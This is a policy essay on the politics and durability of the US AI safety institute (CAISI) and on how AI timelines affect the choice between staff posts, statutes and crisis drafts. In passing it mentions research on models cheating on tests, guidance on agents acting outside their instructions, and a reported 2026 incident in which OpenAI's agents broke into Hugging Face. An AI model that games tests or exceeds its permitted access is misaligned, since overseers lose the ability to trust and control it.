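Collin Burns reportedly lost his post as CAISI's director because of his tie to a politically disfavored company, while Paul Christiano, who had well-known ties to effective altruism, kept his post under both Biden and Trump. Calling the work "security" probably helped the US institute survive through 2025, but it did not save the institute's work on bias or protect its influence in 2026. Support from both parties has done more to keep the institute funded and in existence than to protect its freedom to act.

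### How AI safety came to be linked with one side

Lewis estimated that a government body runs a higher risk of being terminated under a president from a different party than its founder's. But AI safety work also acquired ties other than party while Biden was still in office.

In March 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute was four months old, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment because they feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism, which prioritizes humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. VentureBeat cited at least two unnamed sources for the threats and did not say whether they worked at NIST. Only one of them claimed that the Commerce Department had rushed the hiring. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Christiano anyway, and he still held the post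 well into Trump's second term.

The reported objection was partly about scientific method. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, told VentureBeat he understood why NIST's scientists, who were used to careful measurement, might be uneasy about testing for "hypothetical risks". But he thought Christiano was extremely well qualified for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers that Biden's order had given NIST.

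Four months later Senator Ted Cruz cited the same appointment as a sign of corporate influence. In a letter to Raimondo, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he named Christiano as an example of an official closely tied to the dominant AI companies, because Christiano had once run a team at OpenAI. That job is a matter of record, but Cruz's claim that Dustin Moskovitz was paying fellows at the Commerce Department relied on a New York Post report.

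By the end of the year Cruz was also warning the Justice Department about foreign influence. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he objected that the administration had agreed with the UK, without explicit direction from Congress, to align the two countries' testing of AI models. So before Trump returned to office, Cruz, a senior Republican, had linked the institute's work to Biden, large companies, a billionaire's philanthropy and European regulators.

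Trump's advisers concentrated on Anthropic. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, also defended the company, but as a prominent Democratic donor he was unlikely to persuade Republicans.

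Anthropic's hiring strengthened the association. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that the company hired several former Biden staffers in early 2025, which annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI. Sacks, one of those officials, later complained publicly that it had hired the "Biden AI team".

In 2026 the government began to act against Anthropic. In February the Pentagon effectively blacklisted the company after it refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The Commerce Department followed in June with an export order that barred foreign users from the company's two strongest models. The White House said that the company had made one of them, Mythos, available to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Axios'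 *They screwed us* (2026) also blames personality clashes and poor communication, but its sources are mostly unnamed people on each side.

Burns lost his post after the Pentagon's decision and before the export order. The claim that the White House removed him over his earlier job at Anthropic rests on unnamed sources. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a Commerce Department official said only that the department had "decided to move in a different direction" while Burns was still in onboarding. That is consistent with the reported motive, which the timing makes plausible.

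Christiano may have been safer than Burns because he was not the director and because his critics' complaint was two years old by then. Burns held the centre's most visible post and had worked for a company that was fighting the administration that spring. This explanation is a guess because it rests on only two cases.

### Do the critics have a point about conflicts of interest?

Some of the ties that critics object to were close and are well documented. When Bordelon wrote in October 2023, Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's four-member board while running AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Moskovitz funds. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the foundation had given RAND more than $15 million that spring.

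Critics argued that people in this network wanted government licences for advanced AI, which would suit companies that could afford the process. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, emailed a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal was not final.

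Chip exports raised a similar concern. Ben Buchanan, who helped design Biden's restrictions on chip sales to China, came from a Georgetown centre that received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner. Anthropic, in which Moskovitz was an early investor, later urged Trump to keep the restrictions.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, responded that rules for the most advanced models would burden only companies with vast resources, and so help smaller rivals. RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners". Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The newspaper accepted that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

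The critics are right about disclosure. Matheny had recommended licensing to Congress, and in September 2023 he joined the trust of Anthropic, a company the licences would cover. Lawmakers weighing his advice had good reason to want to know that. The evidence that Anthropic or Moskovitz dictated policy is much weaker, and Clark's opposition to licensing counts against that claim.

In March 2026, Sacks made a better argument that does not depend on anyone's motives. He said that even if Anthropic's motives were ideological, requiring permission to release models would protect big companies from new competitors (quoted in the conservative outlet MRC Free Speech America, 2026). This argument has some force against licences, which a new company would need before it could release an advanced model, but little against the reporting that Biden's order required, because BIS expected that to cover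 only a few well-resourced companies. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he has his own reasons to favour start-ups.

An accusation can damage a position even when the evidence is poor. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast co-hosted by Sacks that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks responded by repeating the charge of regulatory capture. Baker's story is second-hand and names no witness, but a congressional staffer deciding whether to host an AI safety fellow might still hear it.

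### The case for calling it security

Republicans who distrusted AI safety could still want the government to test Chinese models. On 23 May 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China Committee, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a letter to expand the US AI Safety Institute's role (House China Committee, 2025). They wanted it to assess the most advanced Chinese models and compare them with American ones, help companies prevent theft of their technology, and prepare for surprises in the AI competition.

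Eleven days later Lutnick announced CAISI's new mission, which included assessing rivals' models and the state of international competition. The letter may not have influenced him, because the department could already have drafted the mission. But it shows why a Republican chairman was willing to ask for a larger institute four months after Trump took office. The two lawmakers cited DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose January model had alarmed Washington. They did not argue from fairness or public trust, which had been part of the institute's original purpose.

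The security work also kept the institute useful to others in government. In May 2026 NIST reported that developers often gave models with reduced or no safeguards to CAISI so that testers could measure the models' capabilities. Experts from across government could take part in the tests through the TRAINS taskforce, which the institute had set up under Biden.

### What the security label left out

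Paulo Carvao, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, argued that the new name marked a government shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness (Carvao, 2025). CAISI's five focus areas in March 2026 fit that description fairly well. According to NIST, they were the adoption of AI at home, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI, and its protection from adversaries.

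The centre's publications are better evidence of what it was doing. The table counts known publications from June 2025 to November 2026. It leaves out agreements with companies and agencies, and it may miss some publications because NIST's lists are incomplete.

| Subject | Publications | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of a Chinese model or developer | DeepSeek, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 | 5 |
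| Assessments of a particular American model | None | 0 |
| Methods for testing AI | Four research blog posts, draft practices for automated benchmarks, draft guide to testing how much a model helps with a dangerous task | 6 |
| Security, control and monitoring of AI in use | Request for information on the security of AI agents, review of how organisations monitor AI after release, guidance on agents that act outside their instructions | 3 |
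| Bias or public accountability | None | 0 |

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the centre's latest known assessment. It came out on 23 July, six days after the assessment of GLM-5.2, although the centre's own page did not list it in November. The testers gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. It never became able to run arbitrary commands on the target, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The publication strengthens the case that officials exempted Chinese models from the halt they reportedly imposed in June.

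The critics are therefore right that the published assessments concern only foreign models. The assessments include results on American models only for comparison, and the centre kept its other tests of American models private. But nine of the 14 publications are not about any one country's models, and several, including the October guidance on agents, go beyond deliberate misuse. Posts on CAISI's research blog, for example, examine how models cheat on tests, which matters to anyone who worries that an AI system might mislead its developers.

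The critics are also right about bias. The one odd exception is CAISI's test of DeepSeek's models for political slant. The centre published no such test of an American model, though Americans use American models far more.

The word "security" is less clearly the cause of these losses. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework, so research on discrimination would have been at risk whatever it was called. Advocates of that research probably had no way to keep it at the institute in 2025.

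Britain is a fairer test because Labour did not oppose work on bias. It still dropped that work when it renamed UK AISI, but it kept loss of control in the institute's remit. "Security" was therefore broad enough to cover the dangers that most concern AI safety advocates, but it did not cover discrimination in either country.

The word had another cost in Washington, where it strengthened the security agencies' claim to the cyber testing that Trump's June order gave them.

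### Does support from both parties protect better?

CAISI's Republican backers have been important. Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored the bill to make the centre permanent, and Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let it keep publishing.

But the committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill 23 days after Trump had given the centre's most important testing to other agencies, and Budd's letter brought no public explanation. Members of Congress can protect a budget, pass a law or embarrass officials, but however many of them support the centre, they cannot make the White House consult it.

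Companies have the same weakness. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI's role in 2026, but the June order did not mention the centre. Company support can also strengthen the capture argument. In July 2026 Sacks called OpenAI and Anthropic a "duopoly" that was trying to eliminate competition from models that anyone can download, according to Straight Arrow News. If those two companies praise a testing centre, opponents can easily present it as the companies' project.

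Support from civil society can be more useful when it addresses the other side's concerns. In February 2025, when the institute seemed likely to lose most of its staff, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2025) that eliminating it would not make American companies more competitive. Republicans could accept that argument without agreeing with her about AI's dangers.

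NIST's own employees offer weaker protection. The 2024 reports suggest that some had doubts about the institute from the start, and even a fully supportive staff cannot stop managers from giving the work to somebody else.

Public opinion is also hard to turn into protection for a position. Most voters in the exit poll said AI and data centres were important to their vote, but the poll combined the two subjects, so some may have been thinking about the data centre near their home. Voters can also want stricter rules for AI without having heard of CAISI, so a politician could satisfy them by creating a different body.

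Support from both parties still seems better than support from one. Biden's order was mainly a Democratic project, Trump had campaigned against it, and its reporting requirement ended on his first day in office. The institute had backers in both parties and survived the same change of president. The two differed in other ways, such as their cost to companies, so this comparison is only weak evidence. Cross-party support probably helps most when power changes hands, because the new government has less reason to see the body as its opponents' project.

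### Influence that depends on knowing the right people

Influence that depends on one group of advisers can end before the president leaves office. Sacks gave up his White House role in March 2026, and nobody had replaced him by July, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. He moved to the president's outside council of science advisers. Sriram Krishnan, who had worked with him on AI policy, planned to leave by the end of June. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as carrying on their work, which included overriding state AI laws.

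Other people had become more important by then. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took his concerns seriously and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. Within a few months the government had gone from blacklisting the company to consulting it, but in June the Commerce Department still imposed export controls on its models.

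People in AI safety who become close to this White House will be at greater risk in January 2029 than those who stay at NIST. The three CAISSI officials who were expected to move there would be working in offices that the next president will restaff. Democrats could also come to see them as Trump's people, whatever their own politics. Such ties can still matter after people leave government, as when Sacks held Anthropic's hiring of former Biden staff against the company.

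## How should expected AI timelines affect the choice of position?

The choice of position depends partly on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach particular abilities. Influence gained now helps only if it lasts until governments make the important decisions about AI. The sooner those decisions come, the less it matters whether a position could survive a change of president.

### A simple model

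A position loses influence a little at a time, as staff leave and officials stop listening, and sometimes all at once, when the presidency changes party. Let *a* be the share it loses in an ordinary year, *p* the chance that the party changes at the next presidential transition, and *r* the share that survives such a change. After *n* years that include one presidential transition, the expected share left is:

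(1 − a)ⁿ × (1 − p + pr)

The first part applies the ordinary loss once for each year. The second part averages two outcomes. If the same party stays, the position keeps what it had, and if the other party wins, it keeps only *r*. Before a transition, only the first part applies. A bill may never become law, so its result must also be multiplied by its chance of passing.

The numbers below are illustrative. The presidency has a 50 per cent chance of changing party. A staff post loses 20 per cent of its influence a year and keeps 30 per cent after a change of party. A statute loses 5 per cent a year, close to the rate at which Lewis found that federal agencies end, and keeps 80 per cent after a change of party.

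| Position begun in late 2026 | Share left in late 2028, before the transition | Share left in late 2032, after one transition |
|---|---|---|
| Staff post | 64% | 17% |
| Statute, if Congress passes it | 90% | 66% |
| Statute with a 30% chance of passing | 27% | 20% |

The post is worth more than twice as much as the bill in late 2028, the same around the end of 2031, and slightly less in late 2032.

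### Which assumption matters most?

This reversal is sensitive to the assumptions. The post would still be ahead in late 2032 if the bill's chance of passing were below 26 per cent, or if the post lost 17 per cent of its influence a year instead of 20. H.R. 9363, the bill to write CAISI into law, would expire after five years. If Congress passed it this December, it would need at least an 86 per cent chance of renewal to stay ahead of the post in late 2032.

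A bill's value depends most on its chance of passing. Raising that chance from 10 to 60 per cent raises the bill's value in late 2032 from 7 to 40 per cent. For a post, the share of influence lost each year matters most. A post that loses 10 per cent a year keeps 35 per cent of its influence by late 2032, and one that loses 30 per cent a year keeps 8. How much influence a post keeps after a change of party matters less. Keeping 60 per cent instead of none would raise its value from 13 to 21 per cent. The post loses about three quarters of its influence over six ordinary years, and the transition removes about a third of the rest on average. CAISI's losses in 2026 fit that pattern because they happened without a transition.

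The model overstates the influence of staff posts because it assumes they lose none if the same party wins. Trump's successor will bring new advisers whichever party wins. If a staff post kept only 60 per cent of its influence under a Republican successor, the figure for late 2032 would fall from 17 to 12 per cent.

The percentages are also shares of each position's starting influence. A law that gave CAISI's director a place in every White House discussion of AI could start with far more influence than one adviser's job. If it had about two and a half times as much, the bill would be the better choice even for decisions in 2028.

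### What forecasters expect

Forecasts run from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different things. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so capable that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

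On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, at which point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The main reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large speed-up by November. But METR would not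 have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible errors in their modelling. They also assumed that nobody deliberately slows development.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the fast forecasts implied. The METR estimate concerned Anthropic, and Naam used little or no Anthropic data, so both could be right about the companies they covered.

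Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI, in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away. He has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments take the technology more seriously.

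At the other end, a panel of experts surveyed in April and May 2026, before the November estimates, gave a median date of 2050. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), explains that the panel used a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform the top tenth of professionals at 90 per cent of non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the last 18 months and found that experts and professional-standard forecasters had mostly expected less progress than occurred. This is a reason to distrust the panel's expectations for 2028, but only weak evidence that its 2050 date is too late.

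If Lifland and colleagues are right, Trump's administration will make many of the decisions that matter, and whether a position lasts beyond January 2029 hardly matters. If the panel is right, six presidential transitions will come first. By late 2050, the staff post in the model would keep less than 0.1 per cent of its influence, while a statute that passed would keep about 16 per cent.

### Planning for several dates at once

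The blog post *Timelines to what?* argues that people should plan around when the most important decisions will be made, and assign probabilities to a range of possible dates. Its example is someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make each later year of work 40 per cent more useful. If transformative AI arrived at the end of 2033, the two choices would come out equal, because five years of work with the degree would be as useful as seven without it. The degree is slightly better if the calculation uses a range of arrival dates, and clearly better if it uses a range of dates for the important decisions.

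It loses once the post accounts for how much one person can achieve in each period. If AI develops quickly, fewer people will have started working on its risks, and it is easier to predict which companies and leaders will matter. The post therefore gives work a weight of 3 if the decisions come before 2029, 1 if they come between 2029 and 2036, and 1/3 if they come after 2036.

The table applies the same method to the staff post and the bill. The decision dates come from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom the post quotes. The shares left are calculated as of the end of each presidential term, or late 2040 for everything after 2036, assuming a 50 per cent chance that the party changes at each transition.

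| When the decisions are made | Greenblatt's estimate | After weighting for what one person can achieve | Staff post: share left | Bill with a 30% chance: share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 64% | 27% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 17% | 20% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 5% | 15% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 1% | 11% |

On Greenblatt's estimate alone, the two are almost equal, averaging 15 per cent for the post and 16 for the bill. With the extra weighting, the post leads by 33 per cent to 21. The weights come from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and according to the blog post that reports them, they may be totally wrong. Someone who doubts them should treat the two positions as about equal, unless the November forecast leads them to put more weight on the years before 2029.

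The yearly loss may also not be constant. If more powerful officials take over work as it becomes important, as they did with CAISI's cyber testing, small offices will lose influence fastest just as the important decisions are being made, which would reduce the post's advantage.

### Joining the government now

In *AI policy in the US government*, the career advice group 80,000 Hours makes the usual case for joining government early, which is that chances to change policy come and go quickly and people already in government can use them. But the group also warns of low job security, high turnover and posts that depend on which party holds power. The forum post *Considerations around career costs of political donations* advises people who are exceptionally well suited to a Republican administration to consider joining Trump's now.

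The model supports them if the decisions come before 2029. It also suggests that a partisan post reduces expected influence less than it seems to. An appointee who would lose everything under a Democratic president still has 64 per cent of their expected influence in late 2028, and 13 per cent instead of 17 in late 2032. Turnover would have caused most of the loss anyway. The post does more harm to the person's later career, because, as 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* points out, becoming too closely associated with one party can limit the jobs open to them.

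If all that mattered were how long a post lasts, it would be better to join later. A post that someone takes up in late 2027 still has 80 per cent of its influence in late 2028. But joining earlier gives new officials time to learn the job before the decisions come, and nobody knows when that will be.

The model also leaves out how influence can grow with experience. *You, yes you, need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* gives the example of Anthony Fauci, who held a senior civil service post at the National Institutes of Health for decades and in 2020 could draw on the relationships he had built there. His case is exceptional, since at a yearly loss of 20 per cent about one post in 800 would last 30 years. The civil service protection that kept him there is also weaker now for officials who work on policy.

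### Waiting for a crisis with drafts ready

A draft law is likely to survive a change of government because it has no staff to dismiss or budget to cut. The Progressive's *An AI threat looms and we are not prepared* (2026) calls for legislation that Congress could pass as soon as a crisis makes it possible, and for legal authority, established in advance, to shut down a dangerous system. The February 2020 memo recommends that every AI policy organisation write a detailed plan for the one to three crises it thinks most likely, and update it twice a year. It reports that some people found such planning very helpful after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

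The drafts also matter because a government in a hurry may choose badly. *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning* gives the example of strictly limiting the release of models while letting companies keep training them. A commenter objected that such limits would still reduce investment and so slow development. The author replied that the limits would also hide what companies were building and reduce the chance to test weaker models in the real world.

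In the model, a draft loses almost nothing each year but has no influence until a crisis comes. If there were a 50 per cent chance of a crisis before 2029, and a 20 per cent chance that governments would then use a particular draft, the draft would be worth 10 per cent. That is far below the post's 64 per cent, but writing a draft takes much less time than a career.

Governments rarely start from nothing in a crisis. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, compares the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19. In 2008, governments could act quickly through existing central banks, finance ministries and regulators. Covid-19 was a much larger shock, but Chatham House argues that it produced few lasting international arrangements, because the World Health Organization was weak and governments disputed the virus's origins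 and the experts' advice. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that people who wait for a crisis to act need somebody inside government before it arrives. Chatham House proposes giving AI safety institutes a formal role in crisis response and placing their staff closer to political leaders.

CAISI was there first and still lost its cyber testing to other agencies, so being first isn't enough. UK AISI gained influence over Burnham's plans in November 2026, but the model misses gains like this because it only allows influence to shrink. A crisis that doubled the influence of every position would leave their ranking unchanged. A crisis that raised the bill's chance of passing from 30 to 60 per cent would raise its value in late 2032 to 40 per cent, well ahead of the post. In late 2028, though, the bill would still be behind the post, at 54 per cent to 64 per cent.

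### Working through Congress and the states

OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules. Until it does, OpenAI's *AI policy window* promises to support state legislation, including four California bills, and industry standards that companies would develop with or without the government. OpenAI would have to follow these rules, so it has an interest in whether they exist and what they require.

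*Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, an essay from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argues that safety advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties. In the comments, the author calls it careless to have pushed for Biden's AI order with only one party's support, because the order made further laws harder to pass and would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly. The author notes that companies could have reported a dangerous model and then released it anyway. A commenter replied that the order had made safety testing more visible, and that executive action is appealing when Congress seems unlikely to act soon.

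The commenter has a point that the odds of adoption matter. Suppose an order loses 5 per cent of its influence a year and keeps only 10 per cent after a change of party. If the president is certain to sign it, it keeps 90 per cent of its influence in late 2028 and 40 per cent in late 2032, twice as much as the bill. If the order has the same 30 per cent chance as the bill, its expected influence in late 2032 is 12 per cent, less than the bill's. Trump's June order asks companies to cooperate voluntarily, so an order that binds them is far from certain. Sponsors from both parties would probably help more of a law survive a transition, but they can also slow its passage.

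That discount does not apply to state laws that have already passed. Using the statute's numbers, they would still have 90 per cent of their influence in late 2028 and 66 per cent in late 2032. A new president cannot revoke them alone, though Congress can override them. Defending one could therefore be worth more than promoting a new federal bill, if the defence substantially affects whether the law survives.

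The model counts a law as fully effective for as long as it is in force, which overstates how effective AI laws remain as the technology changes. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models a law covers, so that it could update the definition quickly. But a new administration could use that power to narrow the definition, so a change of government may weaken a flexible law more than a rigid one.

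### Investing in people and methods

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid strict rules for now and put the most effort into their ability to act, by spending heavily on expert staff, testing and the power to demand information, because these take years to build. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, also favours policies that would be good on many timelines.

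This is a reasonable answer to uncertainty, but it has two weaknesses. If AI researchers become superhuman in 2027, an office that takes three years to build will be too late. Capacity can also disappear faster than governments build it. A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the essay, objected that it is hard to build an expert staff when the president can dismiss the heads of regulatory agencies at will. A low burden on industry does not guarantee that a policy survives either. According to Winter and Bullock, companies did not object to the basic idea of Biden's reporting rule, but it still ended with the order.

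People are easier to replace than an office if somebody keeps training them. Suppose a fellowship programme places ten people in government every year and a fifth of those in post leave each year. The number in government levels off at about 50. If a change of party then removes 70 per cent of them, 15 remain, but the programme brings the number back to about 36 within four years. A single post does not recover this way, so a donor who wants to influence decisions after 2029 may do better to fund the programme than one well-placed adviser. The programme needs hosts in both parties and a funder who will keep supporting it after such losses. This calculation does not count people who lose their posts and later return.

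Testing methods, such as the UK institute's Inspect tools, can stay in use without a vote or a government post, but the tests themselves go out of date. If models improve as quickly as Lifland and colleagues expect, a test that distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones in 2026 may be too easy to do so in 2028, and somebody will have to pay for a harder one.
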